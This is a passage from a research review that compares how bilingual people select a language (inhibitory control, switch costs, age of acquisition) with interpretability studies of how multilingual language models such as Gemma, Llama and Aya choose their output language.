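The best-known evidence for a similar change in people comes from Talamas, Kroll and Dufour (1999). English speakers learning Spanish saw a word in each language and decided whether the second was a translation of the first. After "man", they might see the correct translation, "hombre", a word that looked like it, such as "hambre" (hunger), or a word close in meaning, such as "mujer" (woman). Less fluent learners had more trouble rejecting "hambre", while more fluent learners had more trouble rejecting "mujer". The researchers concluded that learners gradually shift from relying on the form of words to relying on their meaning.

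Later work supports the second half of this claim. *An ERP Investigation of L2–L1 Translation Priming in Adult Learners* notes that proficient bilinguals tend to be misled more by meaning than by form. It also describes an experiment in which words resembling the translation produced an early brain response when the two words were 750 milliseconds apart, but not when they were 300 milliseconds apart. This suggests that proficient speakers reach the meaning of an L2 word before its L1 translation.

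The claim about beginners is weaker. Even in the 1999 study, the less fluent group had some trouble with wrong answers that were very close in meaning. Altarriba and Mathis (1997) taught Spanish words to English speakers who knew no Spanish, and they too were slower to reject words with a related meaning. Potter and colleagues' high school students, who were not fluent in French, also seemed to go through concepts when producing French words. Sunderman and Kroll (2006) found that words related in meaning interfered with both less and more proficient learners of Spanish, while words resembling the translation interfered only with the less proficient.

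Beginners, then, most likely have some direct access to meaning from the start, and the influence of the translation's form fades with practice. But whether it fades may depend on the task. In *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task*, highly proficient speakers of Spanish and Catalan were misled by both form and meaning when they judged translations, but the effect of form disappeared in a lexical decision task. *Unintentional Activation of Translation Equivalents in Bilinguals Leads to Attention Capture* cites evidence that bilinguals at both levels of proficiency activate translations when listening, so activating a translation doesn't by itself show that someone is a beginner.

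### Why copying is not word association

The model that copies first and translates later makes different mistakes from a learner moving from form to meaning. A learner who accepts "hambre" for "man" has confused it with "hombre", so the correct translation must already have had some influence. The model's error, "irréparable", came from the German word it was given, and could have occurred even if the model had not learned "erroné". To make the learner's kind of mistake, the model would have to produce a French word that resembles "erroné", such as "errant" (wandering).

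Copying is more like guessing that the Spanish "embarazada" means "embarrassed", which people can do without having learned that it means "pregnant". Word association requires a learned link between a word and its translation. It should also work for pairs that look nothing alike, the very pairs that the early model could not translate.

A real counterpart to word association would be an early stage in which the model went from German to French through English words. Researchers could look for one by testing successive checkpoints on the German and French words for "key". If early checkpoints confused "touche" with "clé" and later ones did not, the model would have moved from English words to concepts. This test wasn't run in any of these training studies, but English states did no better than the multilingual average in EuroLLM, which is weak evidence against such a stage.

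The parallel is closer if copying is set aside. Körner and colleagues' account of EuroLLM resembles the Revised Hierarchical Model's account of bilingual people. In both, shared concepts are present early, and languages differ in how well they connect to them. Saying that "sharing grows with fluency" is therefore slightly misleading for both, because the main change is in how reliably a word activates a concept that other languages already use.

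Unlike a student of a second language, a model early in training is a beginner in all its languages at once. It also learns things in a different order. By 9.5 billion tokens, the model in *Copy First, Translate Later* was more than 90% accurate at choosing between right and wrong subject–verb agreement in each of six languages, but it could not yet translate a word without copying some of its spelling. Most students can translate words without copying in their first week, long before they get subject–verb agreement right.

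## How is the output language chosen?

When two languages share a concept, the concept alone does not determine which word to produce. A Spanish–English bilingual can call a dog "dog" or "perro", and a model that has identified FLOWER could write "flower", "fleur" or 花. Psychologists have mostly explained the choice by proposing that speakers suppress the other language. Researchers studying models have tried to find out which layers determine the output language, and whether the language is set before or after the content.

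### Language tags and task schemas

The psychologist David Green proposed the inhibitory control model in 1998. In this model, each word has a language tag that marks it as English or Spanish, for instance. The speaker also has task schemas, which are routines for language tasks such as speaking English or translating into Spanish. A general attention system, which also controls actions unrelated to language, strengthens whichever schema fits the speaker's goal.

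Samuel (2016), in *Do bilinguals inhibit one language to speak another?*, describes how a Spanish-English bilingual says "dog" in English. The speaker forms the concept DOG, which activates both "dog" and "perro". The attention system strengthens the schema for speaking English, and this schema suppresses words tagged as Spanish. The suppression acts on the lemma, the part of a word's entry that holds its meaning and grammar, before the speaker retrieves the word's sounds.

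In Green's account, suppression is reactive, meaning that it acts on words that are already active. The more active a competing word is, the more suppression it needs. Someone who speaks Spanish better than English therefore has to suppress "perro" more when speaking English than "dog" when speaking Spanish.

Samuel cites patients who began switching languages abnormally after a brain injury, which suggests that choosing a language is a separate ability from knowing it. The evidence is weaker that the system for choosing a language also controls other actions. Some studies found that bilinguals were better than monolinguals at ignoring irrelevant information in tasks without words, which could mean that speaking two languages trains a general ability to suppress things. Several attempts to repeat this result failed.

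### Why the stronger language should be harder to return to

In a switching experiment, people name a series of digits or pictures, and a cue usually indicates which language to use for each one. They are slower when the language changes from one item to the next, and psychologists call the extra time the switch cost.

Green's model predicts that the cost depends on the direction of the switch. Let $a_D$ be the strength of the dominant language and $a_W$ the strength of the weaker one. To name an item in the weaker language, the speaker suppresses the dominant language by an amount $k a_D$, in proportion to its strength. If a fraction $\rho$ of this suppression remains when the next item appears, and each unit takes $c$ milliseconds to overcome, the switch costs are

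$$\text{into the dominant language: } c\rho k a_D \qquad\qquad \text{into the weaker language: } c\rho k a_W$$

The switch cost is therefore larger for the dominant language, by $c\rho k(a_D - a_W)$. There is no switch cost when the language stays the same, because the previous item required suppressing only the other language.

Meuter and Allport (1999) tested this prediction in *Bilingual Language Switching in Naming* by having bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language in an unpredictable order. Switching slowed them down, and it slowed them more when they switched into their first language. This makes the prediction a good one to test, because one would expect people to find it easier to return to the language they know best.

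The formula also predicts that switching slows people equally in both directions if they speak both languages about equally well. Costa and Santesteban (2004) found this in highly proficient Spanish–Catalan bilinguals, while Spanish learners of Catalan and Korean learners of Spanish were slowed more when switching into their dominant language. But switching also slowed highly proficient bilinguals equally in both directions between their dominant language and a much weaker third language, where $a_D - a_W$ should be large. Costa and colleagues suggested that such people can consider only words in the intended language, so they do not necessarily rely on suppression. Green's model would then apply only to learners, but later studies found equal slowing in some groups of learners too.

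### What 73 switching studies found

Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, combined 73 studies of switching between two languages, with 239 sets of conditions in all. They modelled the average response time as

$$RT = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 D T$$

where $D$ is −1 for the dominant language and +1 for the weaker one, and $T$ is −1 when the language stays the same and +1 when it changes. (The full model also allows for differences between studies.) The switch cost is the difference between $T = 1$ and $T = -1$, which is $2(\beta_2 + \beta_3 D)$. They estimated $\beta_2$ at 27.13 milliseconds and $\beta_3$ at −3.0. These values give a cost of about 60 milliseconds for switching into the dominant language and 48 for switching into the weaker one.

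The asymmetry is $-4\beta_3$, or about 12 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from −11 to 34. Switching clearly takes time, but it isn't clear that the direction matters. An average asymmetry of 30 milliseconds would be compatible with the data, so the analysis does not rule out suppression.

A larger difference in proficiency between the two languages should also produce a larger asymmetry. Gade and colleagues tested this by adding each group's proficiency ratio to their statistical model. Neither this ratio nor the time participants had to prepare explained when the asymmetry appears. However, most of the studies asked participants to rate their own proficiency, so the ratio may be too crude to show an effect.

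Some studies have even found that switching into the weaker language slows people down more than switching into the dominant one. One suggested explanation is that people suppress their dominant language throughout an experiment with frequent switches. If they suppress it too much, it temporarily becomes the weaker language and the asymmetry reverses. They should then also name things more slowly in their dominant language overall. Some studies did find this overall slowing, but without a reversed asymmetry. With this addition, the suppression account can explain a larger, equal or smaller slowdown when switching into the dominant language, so none of these results is strong evidence for it.

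### Explanations without suppression

Switch costs might also come from activation that has not yet faded. *Effects of Naming Language and Switch Predictability on Switch Costs* describes a model in which the language someone has just used stays active and interferes with the next one. This could also explain why switch costs can be larger when returning to the dominant language. To speak the weaker language, a person may have to raise its activation by at least $a_D - a_W$, the difference in activation between the two languages. The dominant language needs no such boost, but any boost remaining in the weaker language interferes with the switch back.

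Finkbeiner, Almeida and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which Samuel discusses. They suggest that people distrust an answer that comes to mind very quickly after a switch, reject it, and have to find it again. This would mostly affect L1 words, which come to mind fastest. Their participants named digits in both languages but pictures only in L1. The digits showed the usual asymmetry, but switching from a digit in L2 to a picture in L1 caused no extra delay. If naming the digit had suppressed the whole of L1, naming the picture should have been slower too. In an experiment entirely in English, switching also caused a longer delay for words that come to mind easily, such as "dog", than for slower ones such as "puppy".

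A defender of Green's model could plausibly reply that people suppress only the words that compete in a particular task, here the L1 names of digits. But the suppression would still have to spread from the competing word to the other digit names. When a Spanish speaker says "three" in English, the competitor is "tres". If the next item is 5 and they have to answer in Spanish, suppressing "tres" alone would not slow down "cinco".

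Other findings raise doubts about whether translations compete at all. When bilinguals name a picture of a table in English while ignoring a printed word, they respond faster if that word is "mesa", Spanish for "table". If words from both languages competed, "mesa" should slow them down more than any other word.

The asymmetry may also depend on the task. Reynolds, Schlöffel and Peressotti (2016), in *Asymmetric Switch Costs in Numeral Naming and Number Word Reading*, note that studies have reported it in speaking but not in comprehension. This fits the idea that people suppress a language when choosing words, since readers don't choose the language of the text, but the difference could also be explained by how quickly people think of an answer to say.

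Experiments with three languages provide a better test. Suppose someone names three items in English, Spanish and English, or in French, Spanish and English. If they had to suppress English to speak Spanish, they should name the last item more slowly in the first series, because they have only just stopped using English. If a language stays active after use, they should name it faster in the first series. Experiments have found that people are slower, which is the best behavioural evidence discussed here for Green's model. Gade and colleagues left these studies out of their analysis because there were only a few.

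### A switch to English before any content

To find out when language models determine the language and the content of a translation, Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages and badly between another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They took the hidden state at the last position of the prompt that gave the good translation, where the model is about to start translating, and patched it into the one that gave the bad translation, one layer at a time. They did this only for the first token of the translation, and the model wrote the rest without further changes.

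They compared four kinds of donor state:

| Donor | Where it comes from | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The same sentence in the good direction | Language and the right content |
| Shuffled | A different sentence in the good direction | Language and the wrong content |
| Mean | The average over all sentences in the good direction, rescaled to normal length | Language and little specific content |
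| Mean difference | The good direction's average minus the bad direction's, added to the existing state | A change of language, without replacing the existing content |

If only the matched donor helps, the state must contain information about the particular sentence. If all four donors help equally, the state supplies only general information, such as the language of the answer.

The main model was the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Qian and Scherrer measured quality with chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference. Six of their pairs combined a good direction into English with a bad direction into another language. On these pairs, patching improved the match with the English reference by the following number of points:

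| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, no donor improved the score by as much as 2 points. At layer 16, a state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so the state must have supplied the language and not the content. The model was still translating its own sentence, which it could read at earlier positions. Depending on the pair, 68% to 94% of the answers were in English.

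### When the content arrives

To isolate content, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs of translation directions with the same target language, so patching could improve the translation but not change its language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. This drop would be expected if the state already contains content at that layer, because the shuffled donor supplies the wrong sentence.

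The effect was much larger in a reading comprehension test, where the model read a passage and chose one of four answers. The researchers selected questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. With the matched donor, it answered 22% of these correctly at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy stayed near 25%, the rate for guessing.

Removing the sentence-specific features from the matched donor improved translations into English by 4.60 points at layer 16, but made them worse by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 points at layer 28. These features therefore seem to interfere with translation at layer 16 but to be necessary one layer later.

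When the good direction ended in a language other than English, the output language usually changed only from layers 22 to 24, and it changed less often than when the good direction ended in English. In pairs with a bad direction into Khmer, patching changed the output to Chinese in 44% of cases and to Hindi in 42%. It changed Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in 12% of cases and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. Qian and Scherrer conclude that Gemma starts with English as the default, then adds the content, and sets the final language last.

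The switch at layer 16 does not by itself show that English is a default, because the donor came from a prompt that asked for English. The comparison with other languages matters more, because if the model stored every requested language at the last position by layer 16, a donor from a prompt asking for Chinese should have had the same effect there.

The logit lens gives similar results without patching. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the combined probability of common English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When it translated into Russian, the combined probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The usual doubts about the lens apply, but two such different methods are unlikely to give the same layers by coincidence.

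However, the name "English default" may be too narrow. Widely used languages in Latin script changed the output at about the same layers as English did, so the default might be a broader group of languages, of which English is the most common.

Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
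| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy with matched donor | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Reading accuracy with shuffled donor | 27% | 25% | 23% |

The accuracies are for the final layer tested. Llama switched to English gradually over layers 10 to 13, so its first two stages are harder to separate. A model may also settle the content or language earlier at another position, which these experiments would miss. The results are therefore strong evidence about what the last position contains, but weaker evidence about where the model makes the choice.

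### Does language or content come first?

Dumas and colleagues found that Llama-2 determines the output language before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, report what looks like the opposite order when XGLM and EuroLLM recall facts. Each fact they studied has a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an answer (Paris).

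They patched the last position of an English sentence into another sentence. Their examples show what the patched state can supply:

| Patched from | Patched into | Answer | Supplied by the patched state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | Relation |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | París | Relation, but not language |
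| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, not Berlín | Language, but not the answer |

The researchers got answers of the second kind when they patched the middle layers, and answers of the third kind when they patched somewhat later ones. At even later layers, the patched state contained the whole answer. The relation therefore came first, then the language, and then the answer.

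This is compatible with the order that Dumas and colleagues found, although both papers describe the two results as different. Dumas and colleagues used only translation prompts, so patching could not show when the model identified the task. The concept in their experiment corresponds to the answer in Fierro and colleagues' experiment, and both come after the language.

The disagreement with Qian and Scherrer, who found that the final language comes after the content, seems more serious, but the donor's language may explain it. Dumas and colleagues' donor prompt asked for Italian, and Fierro and colleagues' donors were always in English. Both are widely used languages written in Latin script, and such languages settled early in Gemma too. Repeating the two experiments with donors in Russian or Chinese would test this explanation. If it's wrong, the order probably depends on the task or the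 model.

This depends partly on the model's design. Fierro and colleagues also tested mT5, which has one network that processes the text and another that generates the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last position at about the same layers. They suggest that the second network can use the same finished representation of the text at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect different kinds of information in stages.

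In XGLM and EuroLLM, the closest thing to one of Green's task schemas is the state that contains the relation and the language but not the answer. It specifies what to do and in which language, and it still works when researchers move it to a sentence about another country. Feucht and colleagues' function vector heads also resemble a task schema, because they changed the output language without changing the concept. Neither result shows that a schema suppresses anything.

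### Neurons and features that affect the output language

Earlier research looked for language control in individual neurons, the units that compute each layer's update. In 2024, Tang and colleagues searched for neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. Let $p_\ell$ be the proportion of tokens in language $\ell$ on which a neuron is active. Dividing by the total over all languages gives shares $q_\ell$, and their entropy is

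$$H = -\sum_\ell q_\ell \log_2 q_\ell$$

With five languages, a neuron's entropy is zero if it is active in only one and 2.32 bits if it is equally active in all of them. Tang and colleagues classified the neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific. Most of these were in the first and last layers. Switching off the neurons for one language mainly harmed the model's performance in that language. The researchers could also change the language of the output by switching some sets off and others on.

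This method can't distinguish neurons that detect the input language from those that set the output language. Ordinary French text is followed by more French, so both kinds will be active on it. A prompt to translate "fleur" into Chinese separates them, because neurons that detect French should respond to the word "fleur" and neurons that set the output to Chinese should respond to the instruction.

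In 2025, Tezuka and Inoue proposed that some of these neurons act as "transfer neurons". Those in the early layers would move the hidden state from a region typical of one language to a shared region, and those in the late layers would move it to the region for the output language. This would explain why language-specific neurons are concentrated at both ends of a model. It also suggests that the language the late neurons move the state to may depend on information from much earlier layers, such as an instruction in the prompt.

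The English switch in Gemma does not seem to depend on a few recognisable features. Adding or removing the features that Qian and Scherrer had identified for each language left the output in English in at most 5% of cases, while patching the whole state or adding the mean difference put 76% to 97% of the answers into English. The switch therefore behaves like a single direction in the hidden states, but not one that their features describe well. (In Qwen and Llama, the networks that extract features reproduced the hidden states too poorly for a fair test.)

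In Anthropic's graphs for "the opposite of small", the shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. In French and Chinese, more of the influence passed through features for producing a word in that language. A feature for an English quotation had only a weak effect on the features that produce the English word. It acted mainly by suppressing another feature that lowers the score of "large" and raises the scores of its translations.

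English therefore seems to be a default in Claude 3.5 Haiku as well, at least for this sentence. The model outputs a word in another language only when a signal favours it over the English word, and an English context removes this signal.

### Answers in the wrong language

If a model starts from English, it should sometimes fail to switch to the target language. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues studied this error, called language confusion, systematically. They found that it was common in several Llama and Mistral chat models and that models trained mainly on English were more prone to it. In 2025, Nie and colleagues traced many of these errors to the last layers, where the model failed to move from English to the target language. They reduced the errors by editing a small set of neurons.

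Later training can make the problem worse, as Krasnodębska and colleagues' training on English refusals did in their smaller model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) measured the language in which models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. The table shows the percentage of reasoning texts that contained any Japanese when the questions were in Japanese:

| Test | Qwen-3-8B | Version with more training on Japanese text | Version also rewarded for reasoning in Japanese |
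|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33 | 53 | 100 |
| Programming | 43 | 61 | 100 |
| Science | 34 | 73 | 100 |

These numbers probably overstate how often the first two models reason in Japanese, because a single character of hiragana, a script used only for Japanese, was enough for reasoning to count as Japanese. They also don't measure how often a model replies in the wrong language, since it can reason in English and still reply in Japanese.

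Rewarding Qwen-3-8B for reasoning in Japanese did not work without the additional training on Japanese text. After 4,000 training steps, 6 of 192 outputs contained Japanese reasoning, and after 15,000 steps there were still 6. In every case, the task had asked for Japanese. The version with the additional training reasoned in Japanese 100% of the time within a few hundred steps. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward a behaviour that the model sometimes shows. A model's choice of language thus depends partly on how well it can already use that language.

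Models sometimes drift into a language other than English. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma to translate from English into Kashmiri, a program identified 91.8% of the unpatched answers as Hindi. Gemma translates very poorly into Kashmiri, and the dataset's Kashmiri is in the same script as Hindi, so Gemma may fall back on Hindi as a similar language that it handles better. The program may also have misclassified some bad Kashmiri as Hindi.

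Bilingual people rarely choose the wrong language, according to studies that Samuel cites. Their error rate is hard to compare with a model's, because researchers count people's slips by the word and usually count models' errors by the answer. A model's errors may also last longer. Qian and Scherrer changed Gemma's state only for the first token, yet most of the translations were entirely in English. Later tokens depend on the altered position and on the English words already produced, so a brief error can keep the model in the wrong language.

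### Suppression or competition between scores?

An English word can become less probable without being suppressed if the score of a Chinese word rises. Suppose that the only possible tokens are "flower", with a score of 5, and 花, with a score of 3. "Flower" then has a probability of 88%. If a later layer raises the score of 花 to 8, the probability of "flower" falls to 5%, even though its score is still 5. The fall in English probabilities between layers 22 and 33 of Gemma could be due to this kind of competition.

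The Anthropic graphs are better evidence of suppression, because they contain features that lower the score of an English word. But suppression in Green's sense should also respond to a word that is already active, increase with the strength of that word, and last long enough to make the next switch harder. The experiments described here show none of these properties in a model, so competition between scores, with some features lowering the scores of English words, is enough to explain the results.

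Researchers could test whether the late layers suppress stronger competitors more by comparing English words that have different scores in the middle layers. They would measure how much the late layers lower each word's score, relative to the average for unrelated tokens. Green's model predicts a larger drop for words with higher middle-layer scores. If the late layers only add a fixed preference for Chinese, the drop should be about the same for weak and strong English words.

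An after-effect of switching would be even more convincing. A model does not have the fading suppression that $\rho$ represents. It computes each new position from the text so far, and anything left over from an earlier choice can reach that position only through attention to earlier ones. An after-effect is therefore possible but by no means certain.

The three-language experiment would adapt well to models. Each line of a prompt could give an Italian word and its translation into a named language, with the languages in one of two orders:

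- French, English, Chinese, English
- English, French, Chinese, English

The model has to supply the last translation, say "flower". Both prompts use each language equally often, and their last two lines are identical, but only the first prompt has English two lines before the end. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities that the model assigns after each prompt. The after-effect is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_1(\text{flower})}{P_1(\text{花})} - \log\frac{P_2(\text{flower})}{P_2(\text{花})}$$

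$\Delta$ should be negative if the Chinese line leads the model to suppress English because English was recently in use, and positive if recent English text just makes more English likely. The researchers could write the earlier lines themselves, since a model's hidden states depend on the text and not on who wrote it. They would need to average over many words and repeat the test with the languages swapped. To match Green's model closely, the effect would also have to be strongest when the language model returns to English, and disappear when researchers remove from the Chinese line the features that count against English.

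## What do the dominant language and the order of learning change?

Switching experiments usually compare a speaker's dominant language with a weaker one, but "dominant" can mean the language the speaker learned first, knows best, uses most now or has heard most over a lifetime. For a Dutch student who learned English at school, Dutch is dominant in all four senses, so a study of such students cannot show which one matters. This is a problem for comparing people with models, because the Revised Hierarchical Model explains its asymmetry by the order of learning, whereas Wendler and colleagues explain the English signal in Llama-2 by the amount of English text.

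### Age and years of exposure

Suppose that someone starts learning a language at age $a$ and takes a test at age $c$. Their years of exposure are then

$$y = c - a$$

If everyone in a study is 30, people who started learning a language at 5 have had 25 years of exposure and people who started at 20 have had 10. If the late starters do worse, the cause might be their age at the start or their 15 fewer years of exposure. Testing people of different ages doesn't fully solve the problem, because any two of current age, starting age and years of exposure still determine the third. To separate the effects, researchers have to assume something about how learning proceeds over time.

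Hartshorne and colleagues did this in 2018 with an online grammar quiz that more than 600,000 people took. They assumed that learning slows down as less remains to be learned. In simplified form, a person's grammar score as a fraction of the maximum is

$$g = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_a^c r(u)\,du\right)$$

where $r(u)$ is how fast people learn at age $u$. If $r$ never changed, only the years of exposure would matter. In the version that fitted best, $r$ stayed about constant until the age of 17 or so and then fell. This was much later than most researchers had assumed, and *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites one earlier estimate of three and a half years. The exact age depends on the assumed shape of the curve, though. In 2021, van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a steady decline described some groups of learners better than a sharp turn at 17.

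*The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* treats it as undisputed that early starters have an advantage when they live where others speak the language. It questions whether this is evidence for a critical period, a limited time in which people are especially able to learn a language. A steady decline in that ability with age would also favour early starters.

How far late learners fall short also depends on which native speakers researchers compare them with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* reports scores for two groups of native speakers on the same picture-selection test. The normal range was 83 to 100 in a group with an average of 13.7 years of full-time education, and 89 to 100 in a group with an average of 15.9 years. A late learner who scored 85 would be within the less educated group's range but below the other group's.

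Age may also matter more for a first language than for a second. In *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (2012), Cormier, Schembri and colleagues asked deaf users of British Sign Language to judge whether signed sentences were grammatical. After the researchers controlled for English reading ability and nonverbal IQ, people who had learned to sign later were less accurate, but only up to a starting age of about 8. Those who learned after 8 seem to have already had English as a first language, which may have helped them. If so, a late start does much more harm to someone who has no earlier language to build on.

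### When a first language falls out of use

Studies of international adoptees can separate the effect of learning a language first from the effect of still using it. In 2003, Pallier and colleagues studied adults in France whom French families had adopted from Korea, some after as long as eight years there. These adults no longer recognised Korean. Learning it first and hearing it for years as children had not kept it accessible once they stopped using it. French, their second language, had become dominant.

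Adoptees may still retain some of their first language. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. In Sweden, the advantage was limited to sounds, and the adoptees did worse than non-adopted Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar. In a study described in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, among people who had taken Korean classes for about two years, adoptees perceived the sounds no better than other students. Perhaps the early advantage is real but small enough for other students to catch up.

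Early exposure can also affect how people process a later language without changing how well they perform. Pierce, Chen and colleagues gave French-speaking children a memory task with French speech sounds (*Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, 2015). Children adopted from China before age three did as well as monolingual children, but their brain scans showed additional activity in regions involved in cognitive control, as did those of children who still spoke Chinese.

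These studies concern sounds and grammar. They don't show that forgotten Korean or Chinese words keep any link to their meanings.

Unlike these children, adults who emigrate do not usually forget their first language entirely, as Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. An adult brain might change less easily, or 30 years of Korean might be harder to lose than eight. These explanations are very hard to separate in people, because exposure to a first language starts at birth, so a person's age when they stop hearing it equals their years of exposure. A language model has no maturing brain unless researchers add something like one, so they can use it to study the effects of exposure alone.

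### How much Chinese is 0.13%?

Developers usually mix all of a model's languages from the start of training, so the languages differ in their share of the text rather than in when training on them begins. Models also have no close counterpart to a bilingual person's current use of each language. Ordinary use after training doesn't change a model's weights, so disuse can't weaken a language in the model.

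A small share of the training text can still be a lot of text. Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama-2's training text, but that was 2.6 billion tokens. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives about 100 million words as a human-scale amount of training text. Llama-2's Chinese text would be that short only if the average Chinese word took up 26 tokens. Most Chinese words have only one or two characters, and a character takes a few tokens at most, so the model was trained on far more Chinese than a child hears.

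In total exposure, Chinese in Llama-2 is more like a native language than a language learned at school. It is weak only relative to English. A model may need more text than a child to learn the same things, or the much larger amount of English text may compete with Chinese for the model's capacity.

### Training models on different shares of English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first published in November 2025 and since revised, directly tests the effect of a language's share of the training text. The researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages split the rest equally. They also trained one model without English. All the models had a vocabulary built from equal amounts of text in the five languages.

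To examine the models, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that rewrite part of each layer's computation as features and let a feature from one layer contribute directly to all later layers. They gave each feature a multilingual score based on entropy, much as Tang and colleagues had done for neurons. They rescaled the score so that a feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages and 0 if it is active in only one.

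In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This happened with every share of English and in the model without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. It did not happen in models with only four layers. Shared middle layers therefore don't require a dominant language, though they may require a certain depth. They also don't seem to require much text, since each of the other languages had only about 89 million tokens when English made up 90% of the 3.55 billion training tokens.

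A high score doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, because a feature for commas would also be active in several languages. The study's attribution graphs are more informative. When the models completed a sentence such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", middle-layer features that were active across languages contributed to the answer. In some graphs for the model trained on 90% English data, the late layers had no group of English features, which counts against the idea that the model must always go through English.

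The researchers attribute the weaker results in other languages largely to processing before and after these shared layers. Even with the balanced vocabulary, Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53. Fragments with no meaning of their own made up 89% of the Arabic tokens and 58% of the English ones, so the first few layers had to reassemble Arabic words. In the late layers, the features that produce words in a particular language were weaker for languages other than English. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features in these late layers changed most.

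The shared layers could fail too. Given the Arabic for "The opposite of 'men' is", the model trained on 90% English did not use a group of features for men and women that it used in most of the other languages. Models trained on 50% English or less did use this group in Arabic. The researchers got the right answer from the 90% model by adding the missing features and weakening others that copied "men". But they tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, and strong enough features for "women" would probably produce "women" whatever had caused the error.

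If the study's account is right, a language's share of the training text mainly affects how well it connects to existing representations, as it seems to in EuroLLM. But share can't explain the whole English advantage, because the features needed for the answers were still more active in English when all five languages had the same amount of text.

### Japanese as a dominant language

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared Llama-2 with two models for Japanese:

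| Model | Training text | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2,000 billion tokens | 89.7% | 0.1% |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then another 100 billion tokens | 10% of the added text | 90% of the added text |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens | 50% | 50% |

They applied the logit lens to 166 words in the same kinds of tasks as Wendler and colleagues. When the answer was Japanese, English came first in Llama-2, while Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both languages. In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared when the model repeated a Japanese word or filled a gap in a Japanese sentence. The latent language therefore changes with the training text, as the explanation based on data share predicts.

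Swallow's training suggests that recent text has more influence than its share of the total would predict. Over both stages, the model was trained on about 1,804 billion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, a ratio of almost 20 to 1. Yet a relatively short period of mostly Japanese text was enough for Japanese to appear in the middle layers. This is rather like a person's current use of a language outweighing their total exposure to it. However, Swallow's vocabulary has about 11,000 more tokens than Llama-2's. If these are mostly Japanese, the larger vocabulary may be part of the reason the lens finds more Japanese.

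LLM-jp favoured Japanese in its middle layers when it wrote Chinese, and English when it wrote French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the language of the answer. Shared characters may explain part of this. The researchers chose Chinese and Japanese words that are written differently, but in their example, 原则 and 原則 ("principle"), the first character is the same. A model about to write the Chinese word will therefore also give some probability to the beginning of the Japanese one.

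They also asked a few questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as when the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured answers that fitted the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the right answer. With so few questions, this only hints that the dominant language affects what a model retrieves as well as how it expresses it.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to 54 translation tasks. When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the end, and in a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. English was still the strongest language in Aya-23's middle layers, but the word being translated in this example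 was English, so some of the English signal may have come from the prompt.

The language of the answer changed the lens readings for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the language of the question. Trinley and colleagues describe Aya-23's training text as balanced, but the model's developer has not released it, so nobody outside the company can compare the readings with each language's share of the text.

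### Learning one language and then another

To study the order of learning, researchers have to train their own models. Constantinescu and colleagues used two small architectures, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with 600 million tokens of English and the same amount of German or Finnish. Each model was trained on the text in each language six times. In interleaved training, the two languages alternated from the start, as they might for a child in a bilingual home. In sequential training, the model finished training on one language before starting the other, and did not return to the first.

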